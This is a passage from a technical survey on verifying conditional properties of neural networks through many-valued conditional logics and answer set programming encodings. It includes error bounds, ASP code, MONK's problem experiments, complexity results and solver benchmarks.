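Giordano and Theseider Dupré give no bound on the error, but the weights provide one. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the largest difference between the original and the rounded activation of any unit in layer $l$, for any input. If a unit's incoming values are each off by at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$, its total is off by at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ times the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights. The bias adds no error, because its input is always exactly 1. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so the unit's output is off by at most a quarter of the error in its total. Rounding that output then adds at most $1/(2n)$:

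$$\varepsilon_l \le \frac{A_l}{4}\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

Here $A_l$ is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any unit in layer $l$. The starting value $\varepsilon_0$ is 0 if the inputs lie in $C_n$, and $1/(2n)$ if they need rounding.

Each layer thus multiplies the previous layer's error bound by $A_l/4$ and adds $1/(2n)$. In the example with weight 10 and n = 5, a hidden error of up to 0.1 gives an output error of at most 2.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.35. For a network with exact inputs, three computing layers and $A_l = 20$ throughout, the bounds for successive layers are $1/(2n)$, $6/(2n)$ and $31/(2n)$. Guaranteeing an output error of at most 0.05 would require n = 310, whereas the facial-expression experiments used n = 5.

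The actual error is often much smaller than the bound, because errors with opposite signs cancel and the slope of the sigmoid is small when a unit is clearly on or off (about 0.03 at an activation of 0.97). In the example, the bound is 0.35 but the actual error is about 0.002. However, the solver's program stores the weights to a fixed number of decimal places, which adds an error that the formula leaves out.

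Even a small error in the activations can affect a conditional property, because the original network's most typical inputs may not be among the most typical in the rounded network. Suppose the degrees in C and D are off by at most $\varepsilon_C$ and $\varepsilon_D$. The original network's typical C-elements then have rounded degrees in C within $2\varepsilon_C$ of the highest rounded degree. T(C) ⊑ D ≥ α therefore holds for the original network if every input in this range has a rounded degree in D of at least $\alpha + \varepsilon_D$. With $\varepsilon_C = 0.35$, the range can include almost every input, and the requirement is then nearly as demanding as a strict property.

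A proof without such a margin is exact for the rounded network and only approximate for the original.

### ReLU, softmax and mixed layers

Many networks use one activation function in the hidden layers and another at the output. Giordano notes that φ-coherence extends easily to this case if each unit $i$ has its own function $\varphi_i$. The error bound must then use the largest slope of each layer's function in place of 1/4.

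A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its output can exceed 1, so it cannot serve directly as a degree of membership. If the inputs are bounded, however, each ReLU has a largest possible output $B$. Dividing the output by $B$ gives a degree, and multiplying every outgoing weight by $B$ compensates for the division. For example, a ReLU with weights 3 and 2, a bias of −1 and inputs between 0 and 1 has a largest output of 4. An output of 2.4 becomes a degree of 0.6, and an outgoing weight of 0.5 becomes 2, so the next unit still receives 1.2. The rescaled function is non-decreasing and stays between 0 and 1, so both faithful and φ-coherent models can describe it.

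A tight value for $B$ is hard to find. The simplest method adds up the largest possible contributions layer by layer, and in a deep network the result can far exceed any output that actually occurs. If the calculation gives $B = 40$ for a unit that never exceeds 4, then with n = 5 all its activations round to 0, so the unit has no influence in the rounded network.

Softmax fits less well because its outputs depend only on the differences between the classes' totals. The first class gets a higher output from totals of 2, −5 and −6 than from totals of 9, 9 and 1, although its own total is lower. A higher degree can therefore go with a lower score, which violates even faithfulness. With two classes, the softmax output for one class equals the sigmoid of the difference between the two totals, so a single sigmoid unit whose weights are the differences between the two output units' weights can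 replace both. This does not work for the four-emotion network, so translating it would require an extra rule for the output layer.

### Networks as argumentation graphs

The same equations appear in the study of argumentation, where arguments form a weighted graph whose positive edges are supports and negative edges are attacks. A gradual semantics gives each argument a degree of acceptability instead of accepting or rejecting it. Giordano defines a φ-coherent labelling, in which the degree of each argument with incoming edges is φ applied to the weighted sum of the degrees of its supporters and attackers. If we treat the network's units as arguments and its connections as edges, the φ-coherent labellings are the network's stationary states.

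One of her examples, adapted from other work on gradual semantics, concerns whether to go jogging. Heat attacks jogging with weight −0.8, rain attacks it with weight −0.5, and the two together support it with weight 0.2. With the sigmoid, jogging has degree 0.5 if it is neither hot nor raining and 0.31 if it is only hot. If it is both hot and raining, the weights sum to −0.8 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −1.1 and the degree is 0.25. The joint support corresponds to a weighted conditional with a compound concept, T(Jogging) ⊑ Hot ⊓ Rain. The logic allows such conditionals, although the basic translation of a network never produces them.

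Some principles that seem natural for arguments fail under this semantics. Basic strength matters only for an argument with no incoming edges. An argument with a basic strength of 0.9 therefore drops to 0.5 when it gains an attacker of weight 0, although such an attack should make no difference. This is less of a problem for a network, because the bias can set a unit's starting level.

Nico Potyka's 2021 paper *Interpreting neural networks as quantitative argumentation frameworks* also connects the two fields. As Giordano describes it, Potyka's semantics updates the degrees repeatedly and takes their limit, and the result is undefined if there is no limit. For the oscillating unit above, discrete updates from any starting value other than 0.5 have no limit, but Giordano's semantics still gives the unit the degree 0.5. This difference disappears in acyclic graphs because the degrees stop changing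 after finitely many steps.

The translation also works in reverse. Each labelling in a finite set can serve as an individual, and one can check whether argument A₂ normally holds to a degree above 0.7 when A₁ does. The group has published an ASP implementation of such checks for φ-coherent labellings with finitely many degrees.

### Behaviour over time

Stationary states don't capture how a network behaves before it settles or how its weights change during training. *Temporal Many-valued Conditional Logics* (Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2024) adds the operators "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" from linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing sequences of states. A model becomes a sequence of ordinary models, one per time step, each with its own typicality orderings, so an individual can be typical of a class at one step and not at the next.

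Weighted conditionals can also contain the new operators, such as "eventually". In an example about students, having classes has weight 50, eventually holding a degree has weight 30, and having a boss has weight −40. A student who has classes and will graduate scores 80 without a boss and 40 with one. Both totals include the 30 for the future degree, so the score at the present step depends on a future event.

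For a cyclic network, a temporal property could require that unit D eventually reaches 0.8 in the typical cases of C, and verification would no longer miss oscillating units. A feedforward network computes its answer in a single pass, so the temporal extension is more relevant to its training, where the steps would be successive versions of the weights.

The temporal logic had no implementation when the paper appeared. Alviano and colleagues leave extending their ASP encodings to future work, along with most questions of decidability. They show that satisfiability is decidable when statements are either true or false and there are finitely many typicality orderings, but a network's activations need more than two values.

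## Deciding with answer set programming whether a property holds for all inputs

Once the network's weights are translated into a knowledge base, an ASP solver can search all the discretised inputs for a counterexample, including unrecorded ones. The set of typical inputs must be fixed before the search, and it depends on which models of the knowledge base are considered.

### Canonical models

The φₙ-coherent models of a translated network are the non-empty sets of stationary states of its rounded version. For example, one such model contains only one face, which the network barely classes as happy. That face counts as a typical case of happiness because the model contains no happier one. If T(C) ⊑ D ≥ α had to hold in every φₙ-coherent model, the property would allow no exceptions, because every input with a positive degree in C would have to belong to D to degree at least α.

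Giordano and Theseider Dupré avoid this by considering only canonical models. A valuation assigns a degree in $C_n$ to every concept name in the knowledge base, and so to every unit of the network. A canonical model contains at least one element for every valuation that occurs in any φₙ-coherent model. In a feedforward network the input determines all the other degrees, so each discretised input has exactly one valuation. "Typical" therefore means typical among all discretised inputs. Canonical models can differ in how many copies of a valuation they contain, but this does not change which valuations have the highest degree in C.

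If the knowledge base has a φₙ-coherent model, it also has a canonical model. Adding an element for each missing valuation turns any φₙ-coherent model into a canonical one. This adds only finitely many elements, and the model stays φₙ-coherent because φₙ-coherence is a condition on each element separately.

Strict rules from the user remove valuations from the canonical model. For example, a rule that nothing is both red and blue removes every valuation in which something is both. If the removed valuations were the only ones with the highest degree in C, other inputs become the typical ones. Background knowledge can therefore change whether a property holds, in either direction.

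### A decision in two steps

Alviano and colleagues state the decision procedure for T(C) ⊑ D ≥ α in their 2023 paper:

1. Find the highest degree above 0 that any element of any φₙ-coherent model has in C.
2. Search the elements with exactly that degree for one that violates the condition on D.

If no element has a positive degree in C, the property holds vacuously. Otherwise it holds exactly when the search in step 2 finds nothing. Step 1 takes at most n solver calls, trying the degrees 1, (n − 1)/n and so on downwards until one succeeds, and step 2 takes one more call.

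The unit C from the earlier example, with weights 2 and −1 from inputs A and B and a bias of −0.1, shows how this works. Take n = 5 and the property T(C) ⊑ A ≥ 4/5. There are 36 discretised inputs. The largest total is 1.9, for A = 1 and B = 0, and the sigmoid of 1.9 is 0.87, which rounds to 4/5. So no input gives C the degree 1, and step 1 stops at 4/5. Twelve inputs reach this degree:

| Degree of A | Degrees of B for which C reaches 4/5 |
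|---|---|
| 1 | all six |
| 4/5 | 0, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 |
| 3/5 | 0, 1/5 |
| 2/5 or less | none |

Step 2 finds a counterexample in the third row, where A = 3/5 and B = 0. The total is 1.1, the sigmoid gives 0.75, and C rounds to 4/5 although A is below the threshold. The property holds if the threshold is lowered to 3/5. If the output were not rounded, the only typical case among the same 36 inputs would be A = 1 and B = 0, and the property would hold even at a threshold of 1.

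The ASP program needs only one individual because the procedure examines each element on its own. The program has many answer sets, each giving that individual a different valuation, whereas the Datalog check had a single answer set containing all the recorded stimuli.

### The 2022 encoding

The rules below follow the encoding of Giordano and Theseider Dupré, applied to unit C, with a few misprints corrected. The program starts by choosing degrees:

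```
#const n = 5.
val(0..n).
cls(a). cls(b). cls(c).
nom(aux_c).
1 { inst(X,A,V) : val(V) } 1 :- cls(A), nom(X).
```

The constant `aux_c` will stand for a typical C-element. The choice rule gives it exactly one of six degrees in each of the three named concepts, which makes 6³ = 216 candidates. Most are wrong because the rule picks a degree for C without regard to the degrees for A and B.

The predicate `eval` extends these degrees to compound concepts, with the same kind of rules as in the Datalog program. The weighted conditionals become facts:

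```
dcls(c).
subTyp(c,a,20). subTyp(c,b,-10). subTyp(c,top,-1).
eval(top,X,n) :- nom(X).
```

`dcls` marks the concepts that have weighted conditionals, which are the computing units. Clingo works with whole numbers, so the translation keeps k decimal places of each weight and multiplies it by 10ᵏ. One decimal place is enough here. The concept `top` carries the bias and always has the highest degree. The next rule computes the weighted sum:

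```
weight(X,c,W) :- nom(X), W = W1*V1 + W2*V2 + W3*V3,
    subTyp(c,a,W1),   eval(a,X,V1),
    subTyp(c,b,W2),   eval(b,X,V2),
    subTyp(c,top,W3), eval(top,X,V3).
```

For A = 3/5 and B = 0, it gives W = 60 − 0 − 5 = 55. This is 50 times the true total of 1.1, because the weights are scaled by 10 and the degrees by n = 5.

Clingo has no sigmoid function, so a preprocessing step works out in advance where the rounded output changes. The sigmoid passes the cut points 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at totals of about −2.197, −0.847, 0, 0.847 and 2.197. Multiplying these by 50 and rounding down gives −110, −43, 0, 42 and 109, and W is always a whole number, so the rounding down loses nothing. The predicate `valphi` is then a lookup by interval:

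```
num(W) :- nom(X), dcls(C), weight(X,C,W).
valphi(n,W,0) :- num(W), W <= -110.
valphi(n,W,1) :- num(W), W > -110, W <= -43.
valphi(n,W,2) :- num(W), W > -43,  W <= 0.
valphi(n,W,3) :- num(W), W > 0,    W <= 42.
valphi(n,W,4) :- num(W), W > 42,   W <= 109.
valphi(n,W,5) :- num(W), W > 109.
```

A sum of 55 falls in the interval for 4, so C must have degree 4/5. The coherence constraint enforces this by eliminating every candidate in which the chosen degree differs from the computed one:

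```
:- nom(X), dcls(C), eval(C,X,V), weight(X,C,W),
   valphi(n,W,V1), V != V1.
```

Of the 216 candidates, 36 remain, one for each input. In a network with hidden layers, the choice rule also assigns a degree to every hidden unit, and the same constraint applies to all the layers.

Two rules express the condition on D, which in this example is A:

```
ok :- eval(a,aux_c,V), V >= 4.
notok :- not ok.
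```

What remains is to make `aux_c` a typical C-element. For this the 2022 program uses *asprin*, an extension of clingo in which users define when one answer set is better than another:

```
auxtc(aux_c,c).
#program preference(cwise).
better(P) :- preference(P,cwise), holds(auxtc(aux_c,C)),
    betterwrt(C).
betterwrt(C) :- holds(eval(C,aux_c,V1)),
    holds'(eval(C,aux_c,V2)), V1 > V2.
```

Here `holds` refers to one answer set and `holds'` to the other. An answer set is better if `aux_c` has a higher degree in C, and *asprin* keeps those for which no better one exists, which are the twelve in the table above. Ten contain `ok`, but the two with A = 3/5 contain `notok`, so the property fails.

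### What the correctness result covers

Giordano and Theseider Dupré prove that some canonical φₙ-coherent model violates the property if and only if some preferred answer set contains `notok`. The program is therefore sound and complete, meaning that it proves all the properties that the knowledge base entails and no others. The result holds for Gödel's and Łukasiewicz's rules for combining degrees. It covers concepts built with "and", "or" and "not", as well as knowledge bases to which the user has added strict inclusions or facts about individuals.

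The theorem is about a network in which every activation is rounded to $C_n$ and every weight to k decimal places. Rounding a weight can change a unit's activation when the unit's total lies close to a cut point. With three decimal places, each weight is off by at most 0.0005, so the total of a unit with 17 inputs between 0 and 1 shifts by less than 0.01.

As printed, the encoding can also give the wrong answer when the class is empty. If unit C had a bias of −5, its total would never exceed −3, and its degree would round to 0 for all 36 inputs. No answer set would then be preferred to another, so *asprin* would keep all of them, including those in which A is below the threshold. The program would output `notok` even though the property holds vacuously. Adding the constraint `:- eval(c,aux_c,0).` fixes this, because the program then has no answer sets when the class is empty. The two-step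 procedure doesn't have this problem, since step 1 tries only positive degrees.

### The MONK's problems

Giordano and Theseider Dupré tested the encoding on two small trained networks for the MONK's problems, a 1991 benchmark for comparing learning algorithms. Each problem is to learn a rule about robots with six attributes, such as head shape and jacket colour. Each attribute has two to four possible values, which gives 432 possible robots. The networks have 17 binary inputs, one for each value of each attribute, so a robot with a red jacket has a 1 for "red" and a 0 for the other three colours. Hidden and output units can take any degree in $C_n$, but the program restricts inputs to 0 and 1, so the number of answer sets does not depend on n.

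The network for problem 1 has three hidden units and an output unit o. The rule it had to learn, F1, is that the robot has a red jacket or that its head and body have the same shape:

F1 = Red ⊔ (RoundHead ⊓ RoundBody) ⊔ (SquareHead ⊓ SquareBody) ⊔ (OctagonHead ⊓ OctagonBody)

The solver verified T(o) ⊑ F1 ≥ 1 for n = 1, 3, 5 and 9, each time in under 10 seconds. With n = 1, every robot that the rounded network accepts is typical, so the result means this network has no false positives. Giordano and Theseider Dupré attribute the result to the original network's perfect accuracy. That accuracy makes the result unsurprising but does not guarantee it, because rounding the hidden units could have changed some classifications.

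A network that accepted only robots with red jackets would satisfy F1, so the paper also reports tests of two narrower versions, one without the pair of octagonal shapes and one without the red jacket. Both fail for all four values of n. Since F1 holds, any counterexample to the version without octagons must have an octagonal head and body and a jacket that isn't red. Any counterexample to the version without "red" must have a red jacket and a head and body of different shapes. The network's clearest cases therefore include both kinds of robot. The paper reports no such test for the round pair or the square pair.

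Conditional properties can also help interpret hidden units. The solver verified one formula for each hidden unit, again for n = 1, 3, 5 and 9. The last column gives the number of possible robots that satisfy the formula, regardless of what the network computes for them.

| Hidden unit | What its typical cases have | Robots that fit, out of 432 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | a red jacket, or neither a round head nor a round body | 252 |
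| h2 | a red jacket, or neither an octagonal head nor an octagonal body | 252 |
| h3 | a jacket that is not red, or a square head or body | 384 |

These formulas are necessary conditions, and some are more informative than others. The one for h3 excludes only the 48 robots that have a red jacket and no square part, so it gives little information about what activates the unit. A verified formula is also not a full description of a hidden unit, since a narrower one may hold too. The solver only tests formulas, so a person has to propose them.

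The network for problem 3 has two hidden units and, as mentioned earlier, wrongly rejects some robots. As Giordano and Theseider Dupré state it, the target rule F3 requires either a red jacket and a sword, or a jacket that is not blue and a body that is not octagonal. The network has no false positives, and the solver verified T(o) ⊑ F3 ≥ 1 for the same four values of n. The property of rejected robots, T(¬o) ⊑ ¬F3 ≥ 1, fails for n = 1 but holds for n = 5.

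For example, suppose the network rejects three robots with these outputs, and the rejection of the last one is a mistake:

| Output | Fits F3? | Degree of ¬o for n = 1 | Degree of ¬o for n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | no | 1 | 1 |
| 0.08 | no | 1 | 1 |
| 0.35 | yes | 1 | 3/5 |

The wrongly rejected robot ties with the other two for n = 1 and refutes the property, but for n = 5 it is no longer a typical case. The positive result for n = 5 thus means that the rounded network's false negatives are not among its most confident rejections. (Changing n also changes the rounding of the hidden units, so it may have moved some outputs as well.)

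n = 1 or a strict property is therefore the right choice for finding all the false negatives, while n = 5 gives a more relevant answer about whether confident rejections are reliable.

Both networks are small enough to check without a solver. Running the original network on all 432 robots and checking the record with Datalog would determine whether the same properties hold, without rounding any hidden unit. The experiments show that the encoding works, but they don't show that it can handle input spaces too large to list.

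### Faster encodings

The encoding becomes impractical for networks not much larger than this. Alviano and colleagues report that even a revised version struggled with networks of 20 binary inputs and 150 connections. Much of the difficulty comes from grounding the rule for the weighted sum. Before the search begins, the grounder creates an instance of the rule for every combination of degrees that the incoming units can have. That makes 36 instances for the example unit and 2¹⁷ = 131,072 for each hidden unit in a MONK's network. A hidden unit with 17 six-valued inputs, as in the facial-expression networks, would need about 17 trillion.

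In 2023 they published several new encodings and implemented them in a system called valphi. The new encodings change how the solver finds typical elements, enforces coherence, and represents degrees.

Weak constraints replace *asprin*. A weak constraint attaches a cost to the answer sets that satisfy its body, and the solver looks for an answer set with the lowest total cost, giving priority to higher levels. A negative cost acts as a reward:

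```
:~ query(C,_,_,_), eval(C,X,V), V > 0. [-1@V+1]
:~ witness. [-1@1]
```

An answer set in which the individual has degree 4 in C gets a reward at level 5. Degree 3 gets one only at level 4, so answer sets with the higher degree always rank first. The atom `witness` means that the individual is typical and violates the property. Its reward is at the lowest level, so it favours a counterexample only among answer sets with the same degree in C. In the example, the solver returns one of the two typical inputs with A = 3/5 rather than one of the other ten.

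A single optimisation now performs both steps of the decision procedure. One optimal answer set is enough to decide the property, which fails if the set contains `witness` and holds otherwise. With *asprin*, a positive answer required checking every preferred answer set. For an upper bound such as T(C) ⊑ D ≤ α, the witness is an example that makes the property true, rather than a counterexample.

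Custom propagators remove the grounding problem. A propagator is ordinary code that the solver calls during its search. Once all the units that feed unit C have degrees, the propagator computes the weighted sum, derives the degree of C, and gives the solver a reason for it. The program then needs no rule for the sum, so the grounder has no combinations to list. Alviano and colleagues found this a considerable improvement, but the propagator missed many easy inferences. For instance, if A = 1, the example unit has degree 4/5 whatever the degree of B is, but the propagator derives this only after B has a degree.

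Weight constraints solve the same problem within the rule language. They test whether a weighted sum lies between two bounds, without creating a separate atom for each possible value of the sum. For the unit C, such a constraint can look like this:

```
:- ind(X), eval(c,X,V), valphi(V,LB,UB),
   not LB < #sum{ W*VD,D : wti(c,D,W), eval(D,X,VD) } <= UB.
```

In valphi, `wti` is the new name for `subTyp`, `ind` replaces `nom`, and each `valphi` fact gives the bounds for one degree. The grounder now produces one instance for each degree of the unit, so n = 5 gives six instances however many inputs the unit has. The list of possible terms in each instance grows with the number of inputs, not the number of their combinations. In the tests, weight constraints outperformed the propagators, which were also harder to implement and maintain.

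The order encoding changes how the program represents a degree. The atom `eval_ge(c,X,4)` means that X belongs to C to degree at least 4/5, so an individual with degree 4/5 satisfies the atoms for 1, 2, 3 and 4. Compound concepts no longer need a computed minimum or maximum. A ⊓ B has degree at least v/n exactly when both A and B do, and A ⊔ B does when at least one of them does. The preference for a high degree also becomes simpler:

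```
:~ query(C,_,_,_), eval_ge(C,X,V). [-1@2,V]
```

An answer set gets one point for each degree it reaches, so 4/5 gets four points and 3/5 gets three. All the points count at the same priority level, whereas the base version needs a separate level for each degree. This removes an obstacle to efficient optimisation when n is large.

The order encoding can also tighten the bounds on a weighted sum. Suppose the solver has set A to 1 but has not yet decided B, so the sum so far is 100 − 5 = 95. If each possible degree of B is a separate term, the terms are −10, −20, −30, −40 and −50. Only one can apply, but a solver that bounds the sum term by term subtracts all five and gets a lower bound of −55, which leaves several degrees possible for C. In the order encoding, B contributes −10 for each level it reaches, so the sum cannot fall below 45. The whole range from 45 to 95 lies in the interval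 for degree 4, so the solver can set C to 4 without deciding B. This may partly explain why the order encoding was faster on most of the test networks.

Two smaller additions help with inputs like those of the MONK's problems. The fact `crisp(C)` restricts a concept to the degrees 0 and 1, and `exactly_one` groups mutually exclusive concepts. For the four jacket colours, one group replaces the rule that requires at least one colour and the six rules that each exclude a pair.

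The 2023 version of valphi applies the same activation function to every unit. Alviano and colleagues say the next extension is to let each concept have its own activation function.

### Conditionals over the answer sets of any program

In the encodings above, the answer sets describe the behaviour of a network. *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* tests conditionals over the answer sets of any program. A Conditional ASP program is a pair (Π, K), where Π is an ordinary ASP program and K is a set of weighted conditionals. Each answer set of Π is a possible situation, and K ranks the situations. This is useful when Π has too many answer sets for a person to inspect.

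Statements are simply true or false here, so the score of a situation for a proposition A is the sum of the weights of the conditionals for A whose conclusions hold in it. One example has these weights:

| Typical … | young | has a boss | has classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| student | 90 | −80 | 80 |
| employee | −50 | 100 | −70 |

Suppose that someone is both a student and an employee in situations S₁ and S₂. In S₁ the person is young and has classes. In S₂ the person has a boss, is not young and has no classes. S₁ is the more typical student situation, with a score of 170 against −80 for S₂, while S₂ is the more typical employee situation, with a score of 100 against −120 for S₁.

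For compound conditions, the framework combines scores much as fuzzy logic combines degrees of truth. The score for "A and B" is the smaller of the two scores, and the score for "A or B" is the larger. In another example, a couple plans a Saturday evening. Mary scores 40 for the cinema and 20 for pizza, while Bob scores 10 for the cinema and 40 for pizza. The score for "Mary and Bob are both happy" is 10 if they go to the cinema and 20 if they go for pizza. So in the typical situation in which both are happy, they go for pizza, even though Mary prefers the cinema.

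The paper states that these conditionals satisfy all six postulates of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, but Cautious Monotonicity fails on its own numbers. Suppose S₁ and S₂ are the only answer sets. The typical student situation is S₁, so students are normally employees and normally young. By Cautious Monotonicity, students who are employees should then normally be young. But the score for "student and employee" is −120 in S₁ and −80 in S₂, so S₂ is the typical situation for them, and the person in it is not young. The proof wrongly assumes that the smaller of two scores is at least as large as the score for A, when it is at most as large.

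The implementation resembles the one for networks. A constraint keeps only the answer sets in which A holds, and a weak constraint selects those with the highest score for A. A second weak constraint, at a lower level, then selects a counterexample from these if there is one. One solver call is enough to check a statement of the form "normally, if A then B". If T also occurs elsewhere in the statement, the solver first finds the highest score for each occurrence and then looks for a counterexample in one more call. Both versions run in a web browser through ASP Chef, a platform for composing and running ASP programs.

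The paper applies the framework only to everyday examples of this kind and reports no test on a neural network. A rounded network could serve as Π, since its encoding already has one answer set per input. To rank the inputs by an output unit, K could contain one conditional of weight 1 for each degree, concluding that the output is at least that high. An input's score would then be n times its rounded output, and the typical situations would be the typical inputs defined earlier. T could then appear on both sides of a property, for example to test over all discretised inputs whether typical red octagons are typical stop signs.

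## Which properties are tractable to check

The amount of computation needed to check a conditional property depends mainly on which inputs it covers. Checking a record of stimuli takes little computation, while checking the set of all rounded inputs takes a lot. If degrees can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the knowledge base can use the full language of fuzzy description logic, no algorithm can answer every question.

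### Recorded inputs

Bartoli and colleagues give the time for checking T(C) ⊑ D ≥ α on a record as

$$O\big(|\Delta| \times (|C| + |D|) \times n\big)$$

Here |Δ| is the number of stimuli, |C| and |D| are the lengths of the two concepts, and the O means the time grows at most in proportion to the product. The engine computes one degree for each part of the formula on each stimulus. The factor n accounts for the rules that go through the possible degrees one by one.

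For example, T(happiness) ⊑ au1 ⊔ au6 ⊔ au12 ⊔ au14, from the facial-expression study, has one name on the left side and four names and three connectives on the right, so the lengths add up to 8. With 1,194 images and n = 5, the product is 47,760. Producing the record takes far more work, about 3.5 billion multiplications for the four-emotion network, but an ordinary computer does that in seconds.

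### All rounded inputs

Checking whether a network's weights entail a property requires a search. A question is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can verify quickly. "Does any input give the output unit degree 4/5?" is in NP because such an input is itself the proof, and running the network on it verifies the answer. Finding that input may mean trying an enormous number of inputs. An NP oracle is a hypothetical device that answers any NP question in one step. In practice, an ASP solver answers these questions instead, and it may take a long time.

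Giordano and Theseider Dupré first placed entailment in the class $\Pi_2^p$, which contains questions of the form "for every X, is there a Y such that ...?" Their encoding has this form because the property holds if, for every answer set that violates it, another answer set has a higher degree in C. Alviano and colleagues lowered the bound to $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}[\log]}$, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a number of queries to an NP oracle that grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. This is possible because all typical inputs have the same degree in C, so an algorithm needs to find that degree only once.

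For each v from 1 to n, their algorithm asks two questions:

- Does some input belong to C to degree v/n?
- Does some input belong to C to degree v/n and violate the condition on D?

The questions don't depend on each other's answers, so the oracle can answer all 2n in parallel. The algorithm then takes the highest v for which the answer to the first question is "yes". The property holds if the answer to the second question is "no" for that v. As before, it holds vacuously if the answer to the first question is "no" for every v.

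Alviano and colleagues cite a 1991 theorem by Buss and Hay, which shows that polynomially many parallel questions can decide the same problems as logarithmically many sequential ones. Binary search gives the same result directly here. For n = 5, it finds the highest degree with three questions of the form "Does some input reach at least degree v/5?", and a fourth question checks for a counterexample.

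### Why entailment is this hard

Entailment is also complete for $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}[\log]}$, which means every other problem in the class can be translated into it. Alviano and colleagues prove this with a problem about clauses, which join variables or negated variables with "or". Given a set of clauses, the problem is to decide whether the largest number that can be true together is even.

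For the two clauses x ∨ y and ¬x, the translation sets n to 2, the number of clauses, so the possible degrees are 0, 1/2 and 1. Its activation function is φ(w) = min(1, max(0, w/n)), which is w/n limited to the range from 0 to 1.

| Unit | Incoming connections | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| A_x, A_y | itself, with weight 4 | the truth value of the variable |
| C₁ | A_x and A_y, with weight 2 each | 1 if x ∨ y is true |
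| C₂ | a bias of 2, and A_x with weight −2 | 1 if ¬x is true |
| Sat | C₁ and C₂, with weight 1 each | the share of clauses that are true |
| Even₂ | C₁ and C₂, through helper units | 1 if the number of true clauses is even |

The connection from A_x to itself rules out the degree 1/2. At that degree the total would be 2, and φ(2) is 1, so the unit would not be stationary. The parity calculation starts at 1, and each true clause flips the value. Each clause has two helper units that do this. One is on if the clause is true and the previous value is 0, and the other is on if the clause is false and the previous value is 1.

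| x | y | C₁ | C₂ | Sat | Even₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The property to check is T(Sat) ⊑ Even₂ ≥ 1. Only the second row is typical, because it makes both clauses true. Even₂ is 1 there, so the property holds. If the first clause were x alone, both assignments would make exactly one clause true, so both would be typical with Even₂ = 0 and the property would fail. The typicality operator finds the maximum number of true clauses, and the condition on the right tests whether that number is even.

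The upper-bound algorithm makes four queries on this instance, two for each value of v. For v = 1, some row has Sat = 1/2, and at least one such row violates the condition. For v = 2, some row has Sat = 1, but no such row violates the condition. The highest v for which a row has the required Sat value is 2, so the algorithm ignores the counterexamples at v = 1 and accepts the property.

The units A_x and A_y feed into themselves, which no unit in a feedforward network does. One can remove these loops by making A_x an ordinary input and sending it with weight n² to a new unit. The new unit is 0 if A_x is 0, and 1 otherwise, so it can replace A_x in the rest of the construction. Entailment is therefore just as hard for feedforward networks with this activation function. Alviano and colleagues do not state this step explicitly.

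### If the number of degrees is fixed

In the proof, n grows with the number of clauses, whereas someone checking a network usually fixes n at a value such as 5. Alviano and colleagues do not discuss fixed n, so what follows is an inference from their algorithm.

When n is fixed, 2n is constant, so a constant number of oracle queries is enough for a network of any size. Entailment then belongs to a smaller class than $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}[\log]}$, and it could be complete for $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}[\log]}$ only if the polynomial hierarchy collapsed. Most complexity theorists expect the levels of this hierarchy, which begins with P and NP and includes $\Pi_2^p$, to be distinct.

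Each remaining question can still be hard. For n = 1, all members of a class are equally typical, so the property holds exactly when no input has C = 1 and D = 0. For n = 2, checking entailment can already show whether a logical formula is satisfiable. Let C have degree 1 on assignments that satisfy the formula and 1/2 on all others, and let D be 1 exactly on the satisfying assignments. If a satisfying assignment exists, only satisfying assignments are typical, so T(C) ⊑ D ≥ 1 holds. Otherwise, every assignment is typical and the property fails.

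Fixing the number of inputs as well makes the problem tractable. A network with m inputs has (n + 1)^m rounded input vectors, which is then a constant, so one can run the rounded network on each vector and check the resulting record in time proportional to the number of connections. The constant can still be very large. For example, the happiness network has 17 trillion input vectors.

### Degrees anywhere between 0 and 1

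The undecidability results that led the group to use only finitely many degrees concern fuzzy description logics with general inclusions, which let a knowledge base require C ⊑ D for any two concepts. These logics usually also have roles, which link individuals, as in "has a child who is a doctor". The translation of a network uses no roles, so the results do not show that checking a network is undecidable.

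In *Weighted Conditional EL^⊥ Knowledge Bases with Integer Weights*, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2021) called the decidability of entailment under their fuzzy semantics an open problem and worked with two truth values instead. Any finite set of truth values avoids this problem, because n + 1 values and k concept names give at most (n + 1)^k valuations, and a program could in principle try them all.

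### How far the solver gets

Alviano and colleagues tested their new encodings on fully connected networks with random weights, two hidden layers and one output unit. They generated ten networks at each of four sizes and used either 5 or 10 truth degrees (n = 4 or n = 9). Each query had a limit of 30 minutes on an Intel Xeon processor from 2009. The table gives the results for the order encoding.

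| Inputs | Units | Edges | Solved with 5 degrees | Average time | Solved with 10 degrees | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 580 | 90% | 139 s | 40% | 393 s |
| 20 | 100 | 2,360 | 60% | 30 s | 50% | 24 s |
| 40 | 200 | 9,520 | 70% | 79 s | 50% | 242 s |
| 80 | 400 | 38,240 | 60% | 309 s | 50% | 412 s |

The averages leave out the runs that reached the limit, so they can make a hard setting look easy. The base encoding solved 40–70 per cent of the queries with 5 degrees and 20–60 per cent with 10. It did better than the order encoding in one setting, the 200-unit networks with 10 degrees, where it solved six queries and the order encoding solved five.

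These results are a large improvement on those of the older encoding, which performed poorly with 20 binary inputs, or about a million possible input vectors. The largest networks in the new test have 10⁸⁰ possible input vectors with 10 degrees.

Beyond the smallest networks, the share of solved queries hardly depends on network size. For the largest networks with 5 degrees, six runs finished in 298 to 339 seconds, and the other four did not finish within 1,800 seconds. The fastest run for each size took 4, 15, 67 and 298 seconds, almost in proportion to the number of edges. This suggests that in easy runs the solver spent most of its time setting up the program and needed little search.

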